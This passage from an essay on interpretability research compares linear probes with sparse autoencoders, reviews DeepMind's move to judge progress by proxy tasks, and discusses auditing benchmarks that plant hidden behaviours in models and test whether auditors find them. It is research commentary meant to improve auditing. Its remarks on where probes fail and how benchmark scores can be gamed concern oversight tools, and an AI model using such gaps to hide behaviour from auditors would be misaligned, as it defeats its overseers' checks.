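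A linear probe also reads activations, so these results compare two methods of looking inside, although people sometimes cite them as evidence against looking inside at all. The method that explains less did better. A probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without finding anything the model uses, but that doesn't matter to someone who wants to block harmful requests as long as the correlation holds. It held for DeepMind's new disguises, failed when Taylor and colleagues' models used double negatives, and weakened when Huang and colleagues changed the language of the names.

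Autoencoders could still be useful for explanation if their features matched the ones a network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Recovery may be easier or harder on real activations, but nobody knows their true features, so researchers usually measure how well an autoencoder reconstructs the activations instead. Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer designs with better reconstruction weren't correspondingly better at practical tasks. These results and feature splitting are good reasons not to treat a labelled feature as part of an explanation until an intervention supports it.

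### Usefulness as a standard

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would judge its progress by proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal such as safety. The team advises researchers to try simple methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and to develop something more complicated only when those fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast.

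This standard would have prevented some of the disappointment over autoencoders, because it requires a strong baseline. It also allows a modest case for internal methods. Counterfactual simulation meets the standard on Huang and colleagues' altered prompts, at least against the baselines they chose, and DeepMind's probes meet it on harmful requests. Most of the auditing tools in AuditBench do not yet meet it.

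Critics object that the standard rewards the wrong things. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the uses of the most important breakthroughs are almost impossible to predict, and that Newton could hardly have said in advance how mechanics would change the world. This is a fair argument for funding some research with no known application, but it applies to any line of research, so it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough from this one. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more narrowly that researchers who seek both understanding and better scores will end up seeking only the scores.

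Something can be useful for prediction without being an explanation. A falling barometer, for example, helps predict a storm but doesn't explain it. If a probe and a circuit predicted the same errors, the probe would be better by the usefulness standard because it takes fewer resources, even though only the circuit would explain how the errors arise. An engineer can use this standard to choose a tool, but not to judge whether an explanation is true or complete. Usefulness and explanation are more closely connected when the predictions concern new inputs, which is also where Geiger and colleagues would test an explanation. Huang and colleagues' simulation did well on altered prompts because it tested a variable that the model uses to reach its answer.

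*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the DeepMind post, warns that the harder researchers work to improve a score on a proxy task, the less the score may reflect the goal behind it. This could happen with auditing benchmarks. A team could raise its success rate on planted behaviours by getting better at detecting recent fine-tuning, without getting better at finding a fault that developed gradually throughout a model's training. Sheshadri and colleagues varied how they planted the behaviours as a precaution, and many of the gains they saw on the easiest models disappeared on the hardest ones.
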